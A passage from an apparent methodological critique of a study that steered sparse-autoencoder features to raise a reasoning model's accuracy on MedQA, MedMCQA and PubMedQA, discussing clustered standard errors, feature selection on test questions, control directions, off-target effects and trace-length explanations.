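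Suppose, for example, that the difference between steered and unsteered answers has a variance of 0.30 per question, 0.25 from prediction noise and 0.05 from data noise. The table compares two standard errors for the accuracy gain, one from treating all answers as independent and one from averaging each question's answers first.

| Answers per question in each condition | Treated as independent | Averaged by question |
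|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

With four answers per question, the mistake is modest, and a gain of 2.9 points would still be about three standard errors. With a hundred, the mistake makes the result look more than four times as precise as it is. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that in real cases correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the naive ones when a model answers each item repeatedly.

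The standard remedy is to treat the question as the unit of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers per question, then analyzing the differences question by question. Another option is a clustered standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group. This makes the standard error larger when those answers tend to be right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole questions with all their answers.

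The MedQA gain may be real despite the pooling. If Liu and colleagues averaged several runs, they may have measured it better than they could have with one. But the P value of .002 is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds, and they don't say how they dealt with repeated answers.

### Choosing the best features on the test questions

Even a correct P value can mislead if the researchers chose the features for their accuracy on the same questions. Liu and colleagues don't say which features produced the published accuracies. Their "top-performing features" could be those with the highest ReasonScore, which is calculated without the test answers, or those ranked highest in their overlap analysis by accuracy, which depends on those answers.

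The second possibility would matter a great deal. In a hypothetical test, researchers steer 100 inert features, which change the model's wording but make it neither better nor worse at medicine. They steer each feature once on MedQA and compare the resulting accuracy with a very precisely measured unsteered accuracy. Any two runs differ on 30% of the questions.

The difference between two such runs has a variance of 0.30 / 1,273, and each run contributes half of it. A single run therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.15 / 1,273), or about 1.1 points. Most of the 100 features will score within a point or so of the baseline. The highest of 100 random draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature will appear to gain about 2.7 points, close to the published MedQA gain of 2.9. The top five will appear to gain about 2.2 points on average, and the top fifteen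 about 1.7.

Smaller tests produce larger gains by chance. With the same flip rate, the best of 100 inert features would gain about 4.3 points on 500 questions but only 1.2 on 6,150. The published gains at strength 2 also shrink as the tests get larger, from 3.1 points on PubMedQA to 2.9 on MedQA and 1.7 on MedMCQA. With only three sets, this could easily be a coincidence. The MedMCQA gain, the only one that wasn't significant, is also larger than this calculation predicts if the study used the full test.

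At least some of the features probably had a real effect. Some of Galichin's features helped and others did harm, and if Liu and colleagues ranked 100 features, their MedQA and MedMCQA rankings overlap far more than chance would explain. But selecting the highest-scoring features exaggerates the gains of useful features as well as inert ones, because a feature is more likely to score highest if it was both useful and lucky.

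Holm's correction doesn't account for picking the best of 100 features if it covers only the comparisons between strengths. A simple way to allow for that choice is to multiply the best feature's P value by 100. MedQA's uncorrected P value would rise from just under .001 to about .1, and PubMedQA's from about .00002 to .002. On this assumption, and leaving aside the problem with pooling, only the PubMedQA gain would remain significant.

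The remedy is to choose the features on one half of the questions and report their accuracy on the other half. A feature with no real effect may raise accuracy on the first half by chance, but its expected gain on the second half is zero. Halving the test makes each estimate noisier, but MedQA also has 1,272 separate development questions. Researchers could choose both the features and the strength on those and keep all 1,273 test questions for the result.

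They could then run the model several times in each condition and publish how often it answered each question correctly. Comparing the unsteered runs would show how many answers flip without steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. A single steered run with 37 more correct answers would be weak evidence if two unsteered runs differed on 300 MedQA questions, but the gain would be very hard to attribute to chance if they differed on only 60.

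## Whether the gain belongs to the chosen feature or to any push

Even if repeated runs confirmed the 2.9-point gain on MedQA, it could have little to do with the features that Liu and colleagues chose. Adding any vector to the residual stream disturbs the model, and some disturbances happen to help. For example, if a model tends to pick option B when unsure, almost any push that breaks this tendency could raise its score, even a push along a feature for cooking.

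### What a control direction measures

To find out how much of a gain any push would produce, researchers use a control direction. This is a vector of the same length as the steering vector, but without the concept under test. They add it at the same layer, to the same tokens and on the same questions, and compare the two gains:

specific effect = (A_feature − A_baseline) − (A_control − A_baseline) = A_feature − A_control

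Here A is the accuracy in each condition. The baseline cancels out, so the specific effect alone can't show whether steering improved the model. The table gives three invented control results on MedQA, next to the published accuracies of 0.568 without steering and 0.597 at strength 2.

| Accuracy with the control (invented) | Gain from the feature | Specific effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
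| 0.590 | 2.9 points | 0.7 points | Most of the gain would come from any push |
| 0.568 | 2.9 | 2.9 | The gain belongs to the feature |
| 0.530 | 2.9 | 6.7 | The feature helps, and the control does harm |

In the last row, more than half of the specific effect is damage from the control. A study therefore needs to publish both numbers.

The simplest control is to steer with a random vector of 4,096 numbers, rescaled to the length of the feature's steering vector. Its cosine with any given feature is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so it barely pushes along that feature. This also makes it a lenient control, because the later layers learned to use directions that carry information and may respond quite differently to one that carries none. A stricter control is another feature from the same dictionary that fires about as often but on unrelated text.

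Several controls are needed, because controls also differ from each other by chance. If the chosen feature were no better than k controls, it would still beat all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one in four with three controls and one in twenty with nineteen.

### Steering toward a disease chapter

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) designed four controls for a medical steering experiment. They gave roughly 8,600 hospital discharge summaries to 11 open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and asked them to pick the disease chapter of the main diagnosis. A chapter is one of 17 broad groups, such as infections or digestive diseases, in ICD-9, an international list of diagnosis codes. The correct answers came from codes that professional coders had already assigned to the summaries.

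For each chapter C, they averaged the SAE activations over its notes, subtracted the average over all other notes, and decoded the difference:

v_C = W_dec (mean f inside C − mean f outside C)

The result, v_C, is a weighted sum of many decoder directions, so the experiment tests a concept spread over the dictionary. Liu and colleagues seem to have steered single features instead. The researchers rescaled v_C to length 1 and added it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered with a letter.

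They tried ten strengths, from −100 to 100, at every layer. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half, so they did not use the test questions for selection.

The effect of a push depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B, single features could identify the chapter about equally well at almost any depth, but going from the weakest to the strongest push changed the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others. We would therefore learn very little from a control at a different layer from the chosen feature.

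### The four controls

The first control tests whether the procedure would find a helpful direction in any set of notes, perhaps one that is active on all clinical text. Before building the directions, the researchers shuffle the chapter labels among the notes, so that each "chapter" is an arbitrary mix of patients, and then repeat every step. If directions from shuffled labels raised the correct letter's probability as much as the real ones, the effect would not depend on the diagnoses.

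The wrong-chapter control uses a real medical direction that doesn't match the patient's disease. For a note about a heart attack, the researchers use the direction for digestive diseases and measure the probability of the letter for circulatory diseases. This rules out the possibility that any push toward medicine helps.

Random directions of the same length show what disturbance alone does.

The last control tests whether steering directly raises the score of the answer letter. To score each possible next token, the model multiplies its final vector by that token's row in a matrix called the unembedding. Adding the row for "H" raises the score of "H" without adding any medical content. If the circulatory direction were close to that row, steering would have the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the chapter directions had a cosine of only 0.003 with the rows of their letters, and adding the rows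 at the same layer and strength did not reproduce the effect of steering. This excludes a direct path from the push to the letter. The later layers can still turn "circulatory" into "H", as one would expect if the model uses the concept.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give figures for the random directions on every model. They explain the design of the shuffled-label and wrong-chapter controls but give no figures for them on this task, so we can't tell how far those controls fell short of the real directions.

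### Success and failure across models

The table shows six of the eleven models. All values are probabilities of the correct letter or changes in them.

| Model | Without steering | Change with chapter direction | Change with random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.0685 | Not given for this setting | +0.044 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.0692 | −0.025 | +0.094 |
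| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 0.099 | +0.0058 | −0.035 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.443 | +0.0154 | +0.005 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.0014 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.0057 | +0.009 | −0.003 |

Steering worked in Qwen3-8B, raising the correct letter's probability from 0.376 to about 0.445 (+0.0685), well above the effect of random directions. The +0.044 margin over random directions was measured at an earlier setting, at most a few layers away, so subtracting it from +0.0685 would not give the effect of a random push.

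In MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma, the chapter direction raised the probability slightly, but random directions raised it more. The 95% interval for the chapter direction's gain runs from 0.0030 to 0.0084, so without the random control it would have looked like a small success. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this failure to the SAE, which came from the ordinary Gemma model that MedGemma builds on. That may be part of the reason, but the larger MedGemma also used an SAE from another model, and its chapter directions beat random ones by 0.025.

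In the pretrained Gemma-3-4B, the control was harmful. The difference of +0.041 is almost as large as that of Qwen3-8B, but the chapter direction added less than 0.006, and nearly all of the rest is damage from the random directions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that pushes along the model's own concepts harm it less than arbitrary ones do. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't mean that the push helps.

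Random directions also had two disadvantages. The researchers chose the layer and strength that suited the chapter directions and tested random directions only at those settings. A random direction that does damage at a strength of 100 might be harmless at 10. They also drew only three or four random directions per model. The evidence is therefore stronger as a pattern across the Qwen models than for any one model.

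The prompt included the part of the summary that states the discharge diagnosis, so the models mostly had to match a stated diagnosis to a category. The prompt printed in the paper also pairs some chapter names with the wrong codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, the ICD-9 range for respiratory diseases. If the researchers used the prompt in this form, a model that had learned the codes might have split its probability between two letters, and a push toward the right chapter could have been enough to make it choose the correct one.

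### Why a higher probability may not change the answer

The values in the table are changes in probability, not accuracy. If the correct letter rises from 0.30 to 0.37 while a wrong one stays at 0.45, the model still gives the wrong answer, and if the correct letter rises from 0.80 to 0.87, the model was already right. The answer can change only on notes where the top two letters have similar probabilities.

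The medical model II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, roughly what guessing among 17 letters would give. Steering more than doubled the average probability of the correct letter, from 0.062 to 0.135, but the letter the model usually gave could still have been the most probable for most notes. Random directions also raised the correct letter's probability, by 0.016, possibly because any disturbance to a model that nearly always gives one letter tends to move some probability to the others, including the correct one.

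The paper does not report how steering changed accuracy on the letter task. The +0.0685 for Qwen3-8B is therefore not comparable with the 2.9 points on MedQA, and it does not mean the model classified 7% more of the notes correctly.

### Steering a written diagnosis

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested steering on three models that wrote a diagnosis as free text. They applied the push at every generated token and checked whether the text named the correct chapter. This experiment did measure accuracy, on 1,624 notes per model. The paper reports the gain and the number of flips, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

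| Model | Gain per hundred notes | P | Flips | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | .047 | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | .001 | 136 | 87 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 1.2 | .080 | 118 | 69 | 49 |

Random directions did not help any of the three models, and directions for a wrong chapter made them worse. The paper does not report the sizes of these effects.

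The researchers had to adjust the strength for each model. On Gemma-3-4B, a push that worked on Qwen3-8B changed only 13 of the 1,624 answers, and a random push changed 12. The push was too weak to show whether the chapter direction was better than a random one, because the typical gap between chapters was 667 units in Gemma's residual stream, compared with 18 in Qwen's. Counting the changed answers under each control is therefore a useful check on results that show no difference.

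For each note, the researchers pushed the models in the direction for its true chapter, so they had to know the category of the answer before choosing the push. This is like telling a medical student to think about the heart before showing them a patient with a heart attack. The wrong chapter misled the models, so the controls support the claim that the models use the content of the push. But the extra correct diagnoses may come from the hint and not from better reasoning.

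A sentence in the prompt can give a similar hint. When the researchers told ten of the models that they were specialists in the matching field, accuracy on the letter task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points. Assigning the wrong specialty barely changed accuracy. These gains don't show which method is better, because the letter task is different from writing a diagnosis, but the hint clearly helps without steering.

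Vaidyanathan and colleagues defend their design by pointing out that a hospital often knows the relevant specialty in advance, from the department a system serves and the kind of doctor asking. This is a fair argument for the method's practical use, but the department is a less reliable hint than the true chapter. If a patient on a cardiology ward turned out to have pneumonia, the push would favor the wrong chapter. A realistic test would set the push from the department on record and include patients for whom the department is misleading.

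The MedQA study doesn't have this problem, because steering a feature such as one for protocol alignment on every question gives no information about whether the answer is A or D. In that respect, its gain is harder to dismiss than the chapter results, but the study did not test it against controls.

### Off-target effects

Controls test whether the intended effect depends on the chosen feature. Steering can also have off-target effects, which are changes unrelated to the feature's supposed concept. A MedQA score reflects these only when they change the final answer letter. Studies that examined the whole output or other abilities often found off-target effects large enough to make feature steering seem imprecise.

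In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They steered features with reliable labels on 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model compared each steered report with the original and rated on-target and off-target changes separately. Off-target changes were more common overall than on-target ones. About 35% of cases showed no visible change, and the best feature produced purely on-target changes in only 11.3% of reports.

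One of the features was supposed to represent telling a doctor about a finding by telephone. In an example from Bouzid and colleagues, the original report described clear lungs and no pneumothorax (air around the lung). The steered report didn't mention a phone call, but it added a small pneumothorax and a new collection of fluid on the left side. An error like this could lead to unnecessary treatment.

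Some of the off-target changes may be less serious than they look. The judge recorded a large off-target change if the original report said only that nothing had changed and the steered one described the lungs in detail. Steering also can't add a finding that is already in the report. The researchers used the same coefficient for every feature, which was probably too weak for some and too strong for others.

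The MAIRA-2 results also provide evidence that the effect of a push depends on which feature is pushed. Features that had strong on-target effects when boosted tended to have strong on-target effects when reduced, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation for off-target effects was 0.71. If every push caused the same general disturbance, features would not differ so consistently.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* separates intended effects from side effects more clearly. Clamping one refusal feature of Phi-3 Mini to 12 raised the model's refusal rate for harmful prompts on one test from 58% to 96%. But accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Clamping the feature to 10 instead reduced these losses to about 10 and 13 points.

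To test whether accuracy had fallen because the model was more cautious, the researchers boosted a feature for Western philosophy instead. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that accuracy fell here too, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature. The steered model's output included, for example, the claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The philosophy feature was in effect a control, and it showed that the loss of accuracy did not depend on refusal. The rise in refusals was more specific, since only some of the candidate features that the researchers tried produced it.

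The steered Phi-3 also chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other option. Whatever the cause, this shows that a push can change how often a model picks each answer letter. A push could therefore also raise accuracy by weakening a bias the model already had toward certain letters. The steering strengths used on Phi-3 were much more damaging than those in the MedQA study, where accuracy rose, so the size of the Phi-3 losses doesn't carry over to that study.

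Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) had even less success with individual features in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, a study of bias in MedGemma-27B. They added a misleading hint to MedQA questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a certain wrong answer. The hint changed 135 of the model's correct answers to the suggested wrong ones. They tried to reverse this by removing or reducing the features that the hint had activated most, but none of the 135 answers recovered.

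They then subtracted a single vector, the average difference that the hint made to all the activations at layer 29. This corrected 21.9% of the answers, or about 30. Without the hint, the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers, so it lost about 12. A version with two vectors for two groups of questions corrected 29.2% but kept only 73.0%, which works out to about 39 answers corrected under the hint and 36 lost without it.

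Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the bias is spread over many features, so the model can reach the same wrong answer when a few are missing. Another possible explanation is that they picked the wrong features, since they chose features by how strongly each one fired. They also computed the average vector from the same 135 questions, so it may work less well on new ones.

### Choosing features by their effects

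Supporters of feature steering can reply that many of these failures come from poorly chosen features. The strongest medical evidence for this reply again comes from radiology. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) screened features by their effect on the reports. They started with about 500 candidates per layer, switched each one off on 100 validation cases, and measured the change in the number of errors. They listed a feature for suppression if switching it off reduced errors and for boosting if it increased them.

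In the final test, the researchers set the suppressed features to zero and doubled the boosted ones, then added a fraction of the resulting change to the residual stream. Doubling is gentler than adding a constant because a feature at zero stays at zero, so the model gets no push toward a concept on tokens where the feature is inactive.

They fixed all settings on validation data and ran the test once, on 3,314 X-rays. The reports of all three models improved on GREEN, an automatic score based on correct findings and errors. The score rose from 27.7 to 28.8 for RadVLM, from 28.5 to 31.4 for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3 to 24.9 for CheXOne.

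The RadVLM result is less impressive in detail. Steering recovered 654 missing findings but added 1,112 false ones, and the total number of significant errors rose by 635. The score can still go up because of how it is calculated:

GREEN = correct findings / (correct findings + errors)

A report with 3 correct findings and 8 errors scores 3/11, or 0.27. If steering recovers one missing finding and invents two others, the score rises to 4/13, or 0.31, even though the report now has 9 errors. At a score near 0.277, steering can invent up to three findings for each one it recovers without lowering the score. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed finding is worse for the patient than several invented ones.

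The same features and settings did better on a second collection of X-rays, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that RadVLM made 713 fewer errors in total. This is good evidence that the effect was not tied to the first collection. But the gains are relative to unsteered reports, and the main results include no run in which the researchers edited an equal number of random features. Screening features by their effect makes it less likely that any similar edit would have produced the gains, but it doesn't rule that out.

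Outside medicine, the dispute has centered on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains a target concept. The 2025 AxBench paper concluded that simple methods beat SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the test was unfair to SAEs. They matched features to topics with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, rather than the original labels written by language models, and tuned the strength for each feature rather than using one strength for all. With both changes, SAE features came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

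Prompting still did better, and AxBench doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. Even so, the result is evidence that the choice of feature matters. In a medical example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a chapter direction built through the SAE raised the correct letter's probability in Qwen3-8B by up to 0.038. The plain difference between the average activation vectors of the same notes, added at the same strengths, raised it by at most 0.003.

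### Controls for the MedQA result

Liu and colleagues compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. The choice of feature probably mattered somewhat, since some of Galichin's reasoning features helped with mathematics and others did harm. But we can't infer from this what an unrelated push would have done to the medical scores.

The most direct test would be to steer the model along about twenty random directions and twenty unrelated features from the same SAE, all with pushes of the same length. If Liu and colleagues chose their features for high accuracy, they would have to choose the controls the same way, for example by comparing the best of 100 reasoning features with the best of 100 unrelated features rather than with the average unrelated feature.

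One run of the feature and one run of a control would not be enough to tell their effects apart. If 30% of MedQA answers flip between two steered runs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. A control that produced half of the published gain would differ from the feature by about the same amount. With twenty runs of the feature and one run of each of twenty controls, the standard error would fall to about 0.34 points if all of the noise came from the runs. It would be larger if some of the noise came from the choice of questions.

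As a counterpart to shuffled labels, researchers could calculate ReasonScore with ten ordinary words that are as common in the traces as "wait" and "maybe", then select, inspect and steer the top features in the same way. If these features also raised MedQA accuracy by three points, the focus on reasoning words would have contributed nothing to the gain.

PubMedQA results need a check for changes in how often the model gives each answer, because "yes" is correct for 55% of the questions. Suppose the unsteered model answers "maybe" too often, and a push turns 30 of those answers into "yes". If 5 of the 30 were correct before and 20 are correct after, the model gains 15 correct answers, about as many as in the published result, without getting any better at interpreting the abstracts. Liu and colleagues could test for this without rerunning the model, by counting its yes, no and maybe answers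 in each condition.

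## Whether steering helps only by lengthening the answer

Steering might raise a model's score simply by making it write more. Suppose the model is about to answer a MedQA question after 1,500 tokens, and steering makes it write "Wait" and go back over the case. It may then notice a lab value it had skipped. If so, anything else that delayed the answer might have worked just as well, and we would learn little about the feature from the gain.

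Liu and colleagues reject the idea that steering helps only by lengthening the answer, because accuracy stopped rising while the traces kept growing, and because longer traces within a condition were no more likely to be correct. Neither argument is very strong, but better evidence from other studies suggests that extra length probably isn't the main reason for the gains at strength 2.

### How much longer the traces became

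The table gives the mean number of tokens per reasoning trace.

| Question set | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 4 relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,682 | 1,886 | 2,912 | 1.5 times |
| MedMCQA | 1,287 | 1,500 | 2,457 | 1.6 times |
| PubMedQA | 670 | 861 | 2,187 | 2.5 times |

Raising the steering strength from 2 to 4 more than doubled token counts only on PubMedQA, although Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so "across all 3 benchmarks".

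The increase in trace length at strength 2 is small and, on MedQA, uncertain. The 95% interval for steered MedQA traces runs from 1,671 to 2,101 tokens, which includes the unsteered mean of 1,682. MedQA accuracy was highest at this strength, even though the traces may hardly have been longer than without steering.

At strength 4, the mean trace lengths may not reflect a typical trace. The interval for PubMedQA widens from 652–687 tokens without steering to 1,696–2,677. If it describes 500 independent traces, their lengths have a standard deviation of about 5,600 tokens, more than twice the mean. Because lengths can't be negative, a few very long traces must then account for much of the average. For example, if 6% of the traces ran to 25,000 tokens and the rest averaged 730, the mean and the interval would both be close to the published ones, but a typical trace would be only 9% longer than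 without steering. This is a guess, because it's unclear how Liu and colleagues calculated their intervals, and a few features that produced long traces could also make the interval this wide.

The extra text also seems to contain few new false claims. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini count hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict known facts or the question. On PubMedQA, the average was 1.06 per trace without steering and 0.96 at strength 4, although the steered traces were more than three times as long. The extra text may have been checks of earlier reasoning or just repetition.

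### Accuracy levels off while length grows

Raising the steering strength from 2 to 4 added 1,026 tokens to MedQA traces, but accuracy fell slightly. If every extra token helped equally, those tokens should have raised accuracy about five times as much as the first 204 added tokens did. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to rule out a simple length effect.

But longer answers could stop improving accuracy beyond some point. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy usually rises as traces get longer, then peaks and declines. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the same pattern for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models, whose output eventually becomes repetitive. A length effect that levels off would fit the medical results at least roughly.

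We can estimate how large an effect length might have from an experiment by Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*. They took complete traces from DeepSeek-R1 models of various sizes, cut them to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, and had the models answer from the shortened traces. On 15 sets of 200 medical questions, accuracy rose quickly up to 256 tokens and only slowly beyond 512. Thinking improved the smaller models by 15% to 20%.

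If we take this as 20 points and spread it evenly over the ten doublings from 1 to 1,024 tokens, each doubling adds 2 points. (The formula that Bi and colleagues fitted implies a much steeper rise, but it would mean a gain of 55 points from the first 1,024 tokens, which contradicts the gains they report.)

| Question set | Expected from length, strength 2 | Published gain, strength 2 | Expected from length, strength 4 | Published gain, strength 4 |
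|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.3 points | 2.9 points | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| MedMCQA | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| PubMedQA | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

By this estimate, length could explain most or all of the gain at strength 4 but only about a quarter or less at strength 2. The result at strength 2, where the traces grew least, is therefore better evidence against the length explanation than the comparison Liu and colleagues rely on.

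The estimate assumes that steering lengthened every trace by the same proportion. The average of 204 extra tokens could also come from about 2,000 extra tokens on one question in ten and almost none on the rest. If the model usually stops too early on those questions, a small average increase could produce a large gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues could check this by comparing how much the traces grew on the questions that steering fixed with how much they grew on the others.

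### Why length and correctness can be uncorrelated

The second argument compares different questions within one condition, but harder questions tend to produce longer traces. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

| | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Hard questions | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
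| All questions | 100 | 64 (64%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |

Long and short traces are equally likely to be correct overall, but within each kind of question, longer traces are correct more often. If the extra length causes the difference, making every trace long would raise accuracy from 64% to 70%.

Real models often show a negative correlation between answer length and accuracy. *Medmarks* reports that they typically write more on medical questions they get wrong, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* found that DeepSeek-R1's longer outputs were more likely to be incorrect. The second paper attributes this to overthinking, but harder questions could also lead to both longer outputs and more errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links a model's natural trace length to problem difficulty and the model's uncertainty. If difficulty alone tends to make the correlation negative, a correlation near zero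 could hide some benefit from length.

Liu and colleagues used Pearson correlations, which a few extremely long traces can dominate, and they report only that none was significant. A better test would compare several traces for the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. They seem to have more than one answer per question, at least on MedQA, so they may already have the data.

### Features that lengthen traces and features that help

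The table shows length and accuracy for each of four features, out of the seven with published results in Galichin's experiments on the same model. All four were steered at twice their maximum activation. Token counts are in thousands.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
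| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 46.5% | 6.7 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |

Feature 61104 is the best evidence against the length explanation. Steering it raised accuracy on all three tests while making the traces slightly shorter. Steering feature 16778 lengthened the traces by 14% to 21% but raised accuracy by only about a point on MATH-500 and GPQA.

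Feature 3942 fits the length explanation better. It shortened the traces on all three tests, and accuracy on GPQA fell from 50.0% to 46.5%. On AIME, however, the model got one more answer right with shorter traces. The other five features, including three not in the table, raised both length and accuracy on every test, so longer traces usually came with higher accuracy.

The abstract by Galichin and colleagues makes the gains in accuracy and length look more closely connected than they were. It reports that steering improved performance by 2.2% "while producing longer reasoning traces (+20.5%)", but these two MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2% improvement and lengthened traces by only about 5%, while feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. On AIME and GPQA, the largest gains in accuracy and length also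 came from different features.

These differences in accuracy are uncertain. The AIME gain for feature 61104 is 4 problems out of 30. It was the largest gain among several features, and rounding errors alone can shift this model's score on that test by several points. The feature's gains on the other two tests were smaller (1.8 and 3 points). Still, the feature with the largest AIME gain shortened the traces on every test, which would be an odd coincidence if extra length caused the improvements.

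Accuracy also did not rise with length in Galichin's word-banning experiment. Banning ten random words made the traces 7% to 13% longer, but accuracy was lower on all three tests. A possible mismatch in scoring weakens this evidence. The paper describes the word-ban scores as single-answer accuracy, but the scores without a ban are identical to those in the steering table, where the model took a majority vote over four answers. If only the baseline used voting, that could explain some of the drop.

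### Longer reasoning on medical questions

More thinking can help with some medical questions. In one case from Bi and colleagues, a woman had had nerve damage for eight months, but doctors had discovered her high blood sugar only two months ago. The order of events points to an abnormal blood protein rather than diabetes, the obvious answer. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters chose diabetes when it had 256 or 512 tokens of its reasoning, and the protein when it had 1,024 tokens or the whole trace. A model twice as large answered correctly with no reasoning but wavered between the two answers with its full trace.

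The steered model, however, already wrote 1,682 tokens on a typical MedQA question, so the question is whether a model that has finished its reasoning benefits from being made to continue. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a simple test of this called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software appends "Wait" and the model continues. The software can also end the reasoning early. Budget forcing raised their 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems.

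Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, tried the same on medical questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They had trained Qwen models on medical reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, so these learned to reason in much the same way as the steered model. Forcing them to continue brought minimal improvement. In one MedQA example, a model correctly identified the artery that stops a horseshoe kidney from rising to its normal position. When forced to reconsider, it recalled false anatomy and changed its answer.

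Huang and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the kind of mistakes models make. A model can find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but rereading its work can't supply a fact it never learned, such as which artery blocks the kidney. *MedFact* (2025) reports a similar result for checking Chinese medical texts for errors, where budget forcing brought no gain and led models to flag correct statements as wrong.

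Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the thinking budget to about 4,000 tokens. The average traces in the medical study were shorter than that, so a length effect seems possible there. But a larger budget also lets more traces finish, so the improvement Huang and colleagues found may not come from additional thinking.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, including the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distill, and concluded that longer reasoning helps with complex problems, while concise reasoning with several parallel answers works better on easier ones. It classes PubMedQA as easy and MedQA as intermediate. If length were the main cause of the steering gains, we would therefore expect PubMedQA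 to benefit least, but its gain at strength 2 was the largest. However, its unsteered traces were also the shortest, so they may have had more room to improve.

Reasoning at length can make small models less accurate. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, asking a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points on a collection of medical questions. This result is less relevant to the steered model, whose developers trained it on long reasoning traces.

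### An unsteered model with equally long traces

The medical study does not directly control for answer length. For each question, researchers could record how many tokens the steered model wrote, then use budget forcing to make the unsteered model write the same number. If steering reached 0.597 on MedQA and the forced model reached 0.595, length would be enough to explain the gain. If the forced model stayed near 0.568, the feature would be contributing something besides length.

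"Wait" is an awkward choice for this control because it is one of the ten words ReasonScore is based on and may activate the features being tested. Researchers could instead block the marker that ends the thinking and let the model generate the next word. They could also sample many unsteered traces per question, without forcing any to continue, and keep the one closest in length to the steered trace.

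Liu and colleagues correctly point out that prompts asking for longer reasoning act on the input, whereas steering changes the model's internal activity directly. The comparison is still worth making because the control is meant to produce answers of the same length by a different method.

Even if the forced model shows a positive result, the feature could still be a real cause of the gain. If a feature makes the model recheck its work, the rechecking takes up tokens, and the longer trace is part of how the feature helps. But researchers could get the same benefit without finding or steering the feature.

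Steering can also be compared with majority voting that uses a similar number of tokens. At strength 4, one PubMedQA answer takes 2,187 tokens on average. The unsteered model could write three answers in about 2,010 tokens total and take a majority vote. Steering at that strength is useful in practice only if it is more accurate than the vote.

### How a token limit can change the score

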